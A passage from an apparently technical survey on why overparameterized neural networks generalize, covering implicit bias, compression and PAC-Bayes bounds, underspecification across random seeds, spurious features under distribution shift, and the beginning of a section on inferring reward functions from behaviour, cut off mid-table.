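Some shifts reduce the harm. If s is 2 and w is 0.1, the noise's contribution rises from 0.06σ² to about 0.10σ² in the original example, but with only 500 weak directions it falls from 0.25σ² to 0.12σ², because the weak directions caused most of the harm before the shift. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues saw both effects when they fitted linear interpolators to a two-category version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their variance in the weak directions and improved accuracy, while adding random noise increased that variance and lowered accuracy. Small neural networks followed the theory when the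 inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, but when the inputs had fewer, both kinds of shift increased the error.

An adversary can do more damage with a smaller change by choosing the direction in which the learned weights are most sensitive. In the worked example, the weak part of an ordinary new input is about 3.2 long and shifts the prediction by only 0.1σ, because it is nearly at right angles to the stored noise. A change of the same length in line with the stored noise would shift the prediction by about 10σ without affecting the correct output.

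*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that in the benign setting, as the training set grows, the ordinary excess error goes to zero while the adversarial error grows without limit, provided that the noise does not become too small. This happens even though the correct function is robust to small changes in the input. The worst squared error an adversary can cause grows with the squared norm of the weights. The stored noise adds about nσ² divided by the total variance of the weak directions to that squared norm, which is 10σ² in the example. Making the weak directions ten times weaker protected the signal from shrinkage but raises this figure to 100σ².

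The cause is the noise, not interpolation itself. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator never has larger weights than the correct function, so it stays robust. Hao and Zhang also show that if the spectrum and the signal fall off slowly enough, no ridge penalty makes both errors small. They prove similar results for wide two-layer networks that stay close to their starting weights during training.

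Training against the adversary helps in some settings. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) train a linear classifier on inputs that an adversary has altered. When the data come from two clusters and the alterations are moderate, the classifier fits noisy data and still comes close to the best possible error, both with and without an adversary. Hao and Zhang attribute this result to a low level of noise.

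In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a comparable result for a simplified image transformer. Its error under attack stays small if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, but the guarantee weakens as the alterations approach the signal in size. The noise in their data consists of irrelevant image patches, and all the labels are correct, so the theorem does not cover memorized wrong labels, which caused the damage in Hao and Zhang's analysis.

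## What explains generalization in networks that could have memorized?

In linear models that overfit benignly, a rule selects the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Nobody writes such a rule into a deep network. Many settings of its weights fit the training data, and some predict badly on new data, but ordinary training still tends to end at one that predicts well. Most researchers now explain this by saying that training is biased toward some perfectly fitting functions over others. They disagree about where the bias comes from, and about whether saying it exists is enough to explain why networks generalize.

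### Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights

In linear regression, the preference comes from the optimizer, and a short argument proves it. Let the rows of X be the training inputs, y the list of outputs and w the weights. Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the step

w ← w − η · Xᵀ(Xw − y),

where η is a small positive number. The term Xᵀ(Xw − y) adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its current error. If w starts at zero, it therefore always remains a weighted sum of the training inputs.

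Suppose training ends at weights w that fit the data exactly, and let w + v be any other exact fit. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so Xv = 0, where the rows of X are the training inputs. The vector v is therefore at right angles to every training input, and also to w, which is a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so every other exact fit has a larger norm than w. This preference for the smallest norm is a by-product of the starting point and the update rule, and researchers call it an implicit bias.

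For example, a linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) fits a single training example with features (1, 2) and output 5 whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), it can move only along the direction (1, 2), and it stops at the weights (1, 2), which predict 1 for a new input (1, 0). If it starts at (5, 0), it does not move, because those weights already fit the training example, and they predict 5 for the same input. In general, gradient descent on this problem ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point.

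No comparable theorem covers deep networks in general. For particular combinations of architecture and loss, researchers have shown that gradient methods favour small norms, wide margins or flat solutions, whose weights can change a little without raising the loss much.

### Bad solutions exist, and training can reach them

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for weights that fit the training data but fail on new data. They added a second term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate "poison" set from the same distribution. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers reached 100% accuracy on the training set with or without the added term. Its test accuracy was 97.1% without the term and 28.2% with it. Both runs used the same initial weights and training settings.

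They also followed an ordinary training run on a small two-category problem and started poisoned training from points all along its path. Near every one of these points they found weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5%.

Training can reach weights that fit the true labels but generalize poorly even without the extra wrong labels used to poison a network. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed this in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* by changing only the starting point. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard version of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. They first trained networks on altered copies of the images with random labels, then on the original images with the true labels. A ResNet18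 fitted all the true labels of CIFAR-10 either way, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from an ordinary random start and 56.0% when it had first been trained on random labels.

As in linear regression, training found a fit close to where it began. From the bad start, the weights moved about 0.2 times their final size, compared with about 0.95 times from the ordinary start. Gradient descent therefore does not reach good solutions from every starting point, and its usual success depends partly on starting with small random weights.

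With explicit regularization, in the form of data augmentation and weight decay, the same network reached 94.2% from the bad start, nearly matching the 94.7% it reached from the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can generalize without regularization, but they used ordinary starts. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularization also affects the search, because it penalizes overcomplicated weights long before training reaches an exact fit.

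Noise can have a similar effect. The experiments in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) began from weights with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, since the gradient is zero for every training example. Adding noise to the labels during training kept the weights moving until they reached a flatter solution, with test accuracy within 1% of what ordinary training achieves.

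### How much of weight space does each function take up?

Huang and colleagues doubt that the choice of optimizer matters most. They trained one image classifier with 13 methods, and every version did far better on new CIFAR-10 images than a linear model that fit the training images perfectly, which scored 49%. They suggest that solutions that generalize are easier to find because they take up more of the parameter space.

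To test this, they measured the basin around each solution, meaning the nearby weights with a loss below 0.1. Basins around good solutions were wider, and in many dimensions even a modest difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. In a network with 269,722 parameters, a basin that is 10% wider in every direction has more than 10^11,000 times the volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extended the comparison to MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training data was enough to make the basins noticeably smaller.

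These measurements compare single basins, but small basins could take up more total volume than large ones if there were enough of them. The volume hypothesis concerns this total. It holds that if we draw weights at random and keep only those that fit the training data, the great majority will generalize well. Neyshabur and colleagues had assumed the opposite in 2014.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) attributes generalization to a built-in preference for functions with short descriptions. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) describes this preference as exponential. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with description length, but the preference for each one falls fast enough to offset that growth. A network therefore does not always learn the simplest function, but complex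 functions do not dominate just because there are more of them.

A small calculation shows why this would help. Suppose that one in 2^20 weight settings, about one in a million, implements the correct function, and that each of the others matches any given two-category label half the time. After 10 examples, about one in a thousand of the wrong settings still fits, and these outnumber the correct settings by about a thousand to one. After 30 examples, only about one in a billion of the wrong settings still fits, so 99.9% of the settings that fit implement the correct function. If the correct function took up only one in 2^1000 of the settings, a learner would need more than 1,000 examples to reach that percentage. In this calculation, the number of examples needed depends on the share of weight settings that implement the correct function, not on the size of the network.

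*Deep lifts* proves a result of this kind for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. If a small network can compute the correct function, a large network can compute it with a huge number of different weight settings. For example, an extra unit whose outgoing weights are zero can have any incoming weights. Suppose the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D. When the labels are correct, a randomly chosen large network that fits n examples will probably have an error of at most about wdWD/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The guarantee is much better than one based on the number of weights, but it depends on a small network being able to compute the correct function.

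### Do networks need gradient descent to generalize?

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to train without an optimizer. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights until one set classified every training example correctly. This "guess-and-check" method is practical only for tiny training sets. If random networks were no more accurate than coin tosses, fitting 16 two-category examples would take about 65,000 tries, and each additional example would double that. On these small sets, the networks they found were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by SGD.

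Later work has made the result less clear. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) pointed to confounding factors in these experiments, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). In Peleg and Hein's own tests, guess-and-check generalized worse than gradient descent, and increasing network width improved generalization only with gradient descent.

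Alexander and colleagues then proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. Their learner must reconstruct a large table of numbers from a few measurements. The table has low rank, meaning its rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. The model is a product of several matrices, which serves as a simplified neural network. As the model gets wider, guess-and-check gets worse, until it does no better than random weights drawn without looking at the data. This happens because the entries of a table produced by a very wide random model are almost independent, so fitting some of them gives almost no information about the others.

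Depth has the opposite effect, because the product of many random matrices tends to have rows that are nearly multiples of one another. A deep random model is therefore already more likely to produce a simple table. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for models without an activation function, guess-and-check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent from small initial weights generalized well at every width and depth.

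The preference for solutions that generalize can come from the architecture, the optimizer or both. Guess-and-check succeeds on tiny training sets, but nobody can run it on 50,000 images, so it remains unclear how much gradient descent contributes at ordinary scale. Wilson cites evidence that gradient descent on the full training set does nearly as well as SGD, and argues that the biases of stochastic optimizers are helpful but not necessary. That evidence counts against explanations based on the randomness of SGD. But descent on the full training set still starts from small weights and follows gradients, and either could contribute to the preference.

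### Bounds that depend on how far a network can be compressed

If training favours certain functions, a bound can take advantage of this. The variant of the finite-class bound that gives each function h a weight P(h) in advance has almost the same proof as the original. Instead of an equal share of the tolerated probability of failure δ, each function gets the share P(h)·δ. If the weights add up to at most 1, the total is still at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

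true error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

One way to choose the weights P(h) is to fix a file format for networks in advance and set P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the file for h. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no valid file is the beginning of another. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.693L, so networks that compress well have tighter bounds.

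Consider 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05:

| What the file contains | Length in bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A network compressed to a short file | 20,000 | 0.37 |
| A network that has memorized random labels in ten categories | at least about 166,000 | at least 1.07 |
| The small Inception network, uncompressed | 52.8 million | 19 |

The middle row shows why this bound passes the test that measures such as Rademacher complexity failed. Anyone with the file and the images could recover all the random labels, and typical random labels can't be compressed, so the file must be at least as large as the labels. The bound must therefore be vacuous for random labels, but it can be informative for true ones.

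PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from one network to a probability distribution Q over networks. In a common version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from the prior P, which again must be fixed before anyone sees the data.

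These bounds are closely related to the volume hypothesis. Let P be a distribution of random weights, and let Q be P restricted to weights that fit every training example. If a share v of the weights in P fit, KL(Q‖P) is exactly ln(1/v). A share of one in 2^20,000 gives a bound of about 0.37, the same as for a network compressed to 20,000 bits. So guess-and-check would generalize if a large enough share of random weights fit the training data, but at this share it would take an expected 2^20,000 guesses, which is infeasible.

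### From handwritten digits to language models

Researchers have made such bounds informative for larger and larger networks. Wilson writes that Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that a PAC-Bayes bound was non-vacuous for networks trained on real MNIST labels but vacuous for networks trained on noisy ones. Wenda Zhou and others obtained non-vacuous bounds on ImageNet by compressing the trained network. In 2022, Lotfi and others showed that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

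By the simple formula above, a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, to reach that figure. One way to get such small files is to restrict training to a limited set of directions in weight space chosen beforehand. The file then only needs to record how far the weights moved in each direction. The bound applies to the compressed network and not the original, but Wilson says that networks trained this way often perform nearly as well.

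Language models have far more data per parameter, so the main difficulty is that tokens in the same document depend on each other. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. If its 15 trillion training tokens were independent examples, the bound on the gap in next-token errors would be about 0.05 without any compression. If we instead count documents of 1,000 tokens each as the examples, the bound is about 1.7, which is vacuous.

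In 2024, Lotfi and others adapted the theory to use individual tokens, even though tokens in a text depend on one another, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. The title of a 2025 paper by Finzi and others states that larger language models "provably generalize better". Wilson reports that recent bounds can become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models are often more compressible. Why larger models are more compressible is still an open question, but the growing volume of flat solutions may be part of the answer.

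### Wilson's case that the puzzle is already solved

Wilson concludes from these bounds that deep learning never required a new theory of generalization. In Wilson's view, a learner can generalize with a soft inductive bias, which rules out no functions but prefers some to others that fit the data equally well. Wilson thinks the mistake was to assume that a learner must have a restricted class of functions.

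The simplest example is a polynomial regularized with heavier penalties on higher powers of x. It can still use those powers to fit pure noise. Wilson compared a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty to one without it and to a quadratic. On three regression problems, across a range of sample sizes, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others.

Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that strongly favors smooth functions. The Gaussian process fitted every CIFAR-10 label, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of wrong labels grew. Like the linear regression results, this shows that deep networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still generalize. Wilson does think deep networks are unusual in other ways, such as their ability to learn which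 inputs to treat as similar.

Wilson defines simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function. Nobody can calculate it in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Wilson argues that neural networks and real-world data both favour low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this match explains why one architecture can work on so many problems.

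### Does simplicity explain anything?

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply by dividing the explanation into three claims: training has an implicit bias, the bias favours simple functions, and favouring simple functions leads to good generalization. They accept that researchers have evidence for a bias, but find no theorem to support the last claim.

Their argument begins with the difference between a class of functions and a single function. The classical theorems show that a class with low capacity has a small generalization gap, even if the functions in it are complicated. Sterkenburg had defended a preference for simplicity on this basis in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), but only for classes. Newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one function that training selects, so the classical justification does not apply to them.

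They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. In the regression example with the features (1, 2) and the output 5, for instance, measuring the second feature in units ten times smaller changes the features to (1, 20). The smallest weights that fit the example are then about (0.012, 0.25), and the prediction for the new input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.012. The change of units has changed which function counts as simplest, even though the data and the rule are the same.

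Wilson points out that Kolmogorov complexity is less arbitrary, because switching programming languages changes it by at most the length of a translation program, probably a few kilobytes. That is negligible next to terabytes of training text but not for CIFAR-10, where adding one kilobyte to a 4,000-bit file would raise the bound from about 0.17 to 0.29.

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" in these explanations stands for a substantial assumption about which functions are good. Calling it Occam's razor makes it look like a general methodological principle that needs no further defence.

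PAC-Bayes and compression bounds apply to single functions, so they seem to be a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data also have high weight under the prior, which depends on the problem. They note that Lotfi and others themselves appeal to the large amount of structure in real-world datasets.

The bound also holds without any preference for simplicity. Suppose we list a million very complicated functions before seeing the data and give each a weight of one in a million. With 50,000 examples, every function on the list has a gap of at most about 0.013. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, an online note, makes the same point with programs whose serial numbers are prime. Most of these programs are very long, but there are few enough for the bound to hold. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, one of Sterkenburg's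 co-authors, had earlier argued in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) that a very similar theorem would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis dispute Herrmann's theorem, partly because there may be no such thing as the most complex hypothesis. But they agree that the mathematics gives no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They defend simplicity as a practical way to organize a search. A learner that knows little about a problem can start with the shortest descriptions and move to longer ones until one fits.

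The two sides are closer than they appear. Wilson is right that if a network fits 50,000 examples and compresses to a short file, the bound guarantees that it generalizes, and that this requires only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, not that the world is simple. But some compressible networks fit photographs of frogs and trucks, while almost none of the functions on an arbitrary list of a million would. Sterkenburg and colleagues want an explanation of this fact, which the bound takes as given.

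They consider three ways to explain it. One is that the world itself is simple. They find this too sweeping, and point out that if the success of machine learning is evidence for the claim, the claim cannot also explain that success. Another is that people make datasets simple when they choose categories, collect examples and standardize them. This may be truer of labelled photographs than of internet text, which developers use much as they find it.

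The most modest approach is to explain generalization for one kind of data at a time, using the structure of that data. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have characteristic statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and others found that the preference for simplicity in standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Such explanations can be tested, but they apply only to data with the right structure, so they cannot provide a principle as general as the classical theory.

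## Does success on held-out data settle what a network does on different data?

Wilson's bounds and the objections to them concern new examples from the training distribution. An agent's goal becomes apparent when the situation changes, as it did when the fruit-picking robot moved to the second orchard. None of the bounds described so far settles whether a network that does well on held-out data will also do well on data from a different distribution.

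### Why a bound on true error leaves other inputs open

Bounds based on VC dimension, margins, stability or compression all limit true error, which is a network's expected error on inputs drawn from the training distribution. Two networks with zero true error could still disagree on every input that this distribution never produces.

Held-out accuracy constrains what a network does on rare inputs only slightly more than on inputs that never appear. If one training photograph in a thousand shows a cow on a beach, a network that gets all of these wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. On a collection in which half the photographs show cows on beaches, the same network has an error of at least 50%. More training data from the original distribution would tighten the generalization bound, but the bound would still apply only to that distribution.

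Some bounds do cover distribution shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give their usual form:

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where D is the training distribution, D′ is the new one and d measures the distance between them. One such measure, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same event. If a tenth of the new inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.1, so accuracy can fall by at most ten percentage points. But if two orchards have no kind of apple in common, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

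### Equally accurate predictors that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same true error. The one it returns may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples.

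They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one medical dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the marks. The marks may have reflected information missing from the rest of the image. If so, the most accurate predictor on that data would have to use them, and every retrained copy would share the defect. In an underspecified problem, some of the equally accurate predictors may behave as intended, and retrained copies can differ.

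Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits β = 1.1 and D = 1, which would mean about 0.4% of the population is infected at the peak. It fits β = 0.15 and D = 20 equally well, which would mean about 30%.

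D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the altered ones. The amount of variation depended on the type of alteration, and on brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

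D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. They then measured how strongly each model associated various professions with women, and compared this with the actual share of women in those professions. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task. Good performance evidently did not require strong gender associations, but some random seeds produced them anyway.

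### One hundred copies of BERT

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on this task. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On held-out sentences from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

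McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shallow rules of thumb. One such rule is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. It fails when the subject and object change places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. A copy that always followed the rule would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy had only partly learned to use word order.

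On other sentence pairs, the copies gave the same wrong answers. No copy scored above 4% on pairs with a passive sentence, such as "the student was stopped by the doctor" followed by "the student stopped the doctor". Retraining with new seeds would not have exposed this failure, because all the copies shared it.

The differences between copies seem to reflect separate solutions rather than small variations on one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and others, who found that copies that used syntax and copies that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss. Behaviour can also change within a single run. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models trained on grammatical tasks had steady accuracy on the training distribution, but with some seeds their accuracy on a different kind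 of sentence kept swinging up and down as training continued.

Seeds sometimes affect accuracy on the training distribution too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates that, on one small language task, the standard deviation of true error between runs was 2.08 percentage points for a large version of BERT and 0.21 for a smaller one. Developers can use a large enough test set to find and discard the weaker runs, but not to choose between runs that differ only on inputs it does not contain.

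### How a preference for small weights can select the wrong feature

A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not in some other situation that matters. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured each model's error on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land. Larger models had lower average error, but their worst-group error was at least 42.4%, compared with 26.6% for the best small model. On portraits labelled by hair colour, which is correlated with gender, widening a ResNet raised worst-group error from 25.6% to more than 60%.

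In these experiments, Sagawa and colleagues gave examples from rare groups extra weight during training. Without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. The experiments therefore show that large models lose the benefit of reweighting, not that small models avoid spurious features by themselves.

A simulation with 3,000 examples shows why. The spurious features have almost no noise and match the correct label in 90% of examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorize the other 300. The intended features are noisy. The best rule based on them would get about 16% of the examples wrong, so a model that used it would have to memorize about 480. Memorizing an example requires extra weight, so a learner biased toward small weights will favour the spurious features. If the spurious features matched the label only half the time, a model that relied on them would have to memorize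 1,500 examples, and the learner would favour the intended features instead. Sagawa and colleagues did find that large models had the lowest worst-group error in that case.

Reweighting has no lasting effect on such a learner. In the linear version of the problem, once a model can fit every example, training leads to the same widest-margin classifier whatever weights the examples have. Removing examples from the common groups works better because it leaves fewer examples that the spurious feature can fit. A large model trained on only 3.4% of the portraits, divided equally among the groups, reached a worst-group error of 15.1%.

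The preference for small weights, which helps explain why networks generalize on the training distribution, can therefore lead them to rely on the wrong feature. Relying on it may even raise held-out accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding a spurious feature and achieving low loss on the training distribution. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a practical case where colour helped distinguish trucks from buses. When the researchers strengthened the link between colour and category from 0.75 to 0.9, measured accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the score on an unbiased test fell by 21%.

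### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Held-out accuracy is nevertheless often a good guide to accuracy on different data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to modern networks, and compared their accuracy on original and shifted test sets. After a standard rescaling of both accuracies, the results usually fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of similar images, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Accuracy often fell considerably under the shift, but the original accuracy predicted the size of the drop. Changing a model's size, regularization or training time moved it along the line.

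Miller and colleagues use two clusters of inputs, one for each label, to explain how this can happen. A shift weakens the signal that separates the clusters and also moves them in a random direction. When the inputs have very many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to any given classifier's weights, so the movement hardly affects its accuracy. The weaker signal lowers every classifier's accuracy according to the same formula. If the signal shrinks to 70% of its former strength, an accuracy of 95% becomes about 87.5%, and 99% becomes about 94.8%.

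The argument fails if the direction of the shift depends on the classifier. HANS is a shift of this kind, since its designers suspected that classifiers relied on a rule of thumb and chose sentences on which that rule would give wrong answers. Some natural shifts were also exceptions. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the original hospitals scored from about 50% to 95%.

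Some of the apparent disagreement with D'Amour and colleagues comes from the range of models compared. Miller and colleagues included weak and strong models, and a strong model usually beats a weak one on both test sets. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same original accuracy, so that accuracy could not predict the remaining differences. A strong overall trend is compatible with a spread of a few percentage points on pixelated images, but it is much harder to reconcile with a spread from 0% to 66%.

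### Whether the training data separate the two features

These cases differ mainly in whether the training data distinguish the intended feature from its substitute. CIFAR-10 contains frogs in many positions and against many backgrounds, so a network that relied on one background would make mistakes in training. CIFAR-10.2 has the same kind of variety, and features that worked on CIFAR-10 mostly work on it too. In the training data for natural language inference, sentences that share all their words usually have the same meaning, so a model can do well whether it uses syntax or counts shared words.

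Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this explains many of the straight lines. They find that popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that those benchmarks were supposed to test. Average accuracy can also hide such shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches shifted test sets for groups of examples where the usual relationship does not hold. According to MIT LIDS's *why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best models for diagnosing chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average accuracy there was high. Such a search is likely to find some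 bad subsets by chance, but the examples in the subsets this method found also shared a recognizable meaning.

A few distinguishing examples may not be enough. The Waterbirds training set contains some waterbirds on land, but a large network can memorize them and keep using the background to classify other images. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent can rely on spurious features even in tasks that look easy to learn correctly. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that when mislabeled training data are combined with irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on the original distribution can have lower accuracy on the shifted one.

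### Large pretrained models

Large language models learn from much more varied data, which should distinguish many features that are correlated in a small dataset. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (models saved during training). Models trained on the same text to a similar loss also had closely matching losses on tests of common sense and general knowledge, even when comparing transformers with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Changing the training text made a large difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases. But their main results are averages over standard tests, which could hide disagreements like those HANS revealed.

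Random seeds still matter for particular abilities, but less so in larger models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share of successes generally rose with size. The researchers also replaced the final layers of a language model with half a billion parameters, using 80 different seeds, and trained it further on news and multiple-choice questions. Some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. When they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around or above chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such sudden gains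 to the moment when a model learns the attention patterns that a task needs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar effect of size when models predict ordinary text. Late in training, the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. But agreement between large models does not show that they have learned the intended feature. The copies of BERT agreed on passive sentences too, and if the data make a spurious feature easier to use, more reliable training may lead every model to use it.

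Pretraining on varied data has not removed the problem. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that estimates of a language model's performance on new data can be too optimistic when that data differs from the original data in ways the text does not reveal. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about images involving 124 patterns of spurious correlation, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these correlations. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen, but lowered their overall performance.

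## What do formal theories prove about identifying a goal from training behaviour?

McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT agreed on ordinary sentences but not on sentences where word order mattered, because more than one rule fitted the training data. Several theorems prove the same kind of ambiguity for goals. Some concern an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward function by watching it, while others concern developers who choose the rewards and want to know what the trained agent will pursue in new situations. In both cases the answer is only partially identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of a given kind narrows it only to a set of possibilities. How much this matters depends on how much those possibilities differ and on what each theorem assumes about the agent.

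### Reading a reward function off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell first described it formally in 2000. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards, and an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest expected return.

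Even a perfect record of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function R. If R is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with anything the agent might do.

Less trivial reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart. Potential shaping assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward function to

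R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and others proved in 1999 that R′ has the same optimal policies as R in any environment. On a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices do not affect where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

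For example, suppose the fruit-picking robot is at a poor tree. It can pick there for a reward of 1, or walk to a better tree and pick one step later for a reward of 2. Its work ends after it picks. With γ = 0.9, picking at once has a return of 1 and walking has a return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Let Φ be 5 at the poor tree, 10 at the better tree and 0 once the work ends.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
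|---|---|---|
| Pick at the poor tree | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
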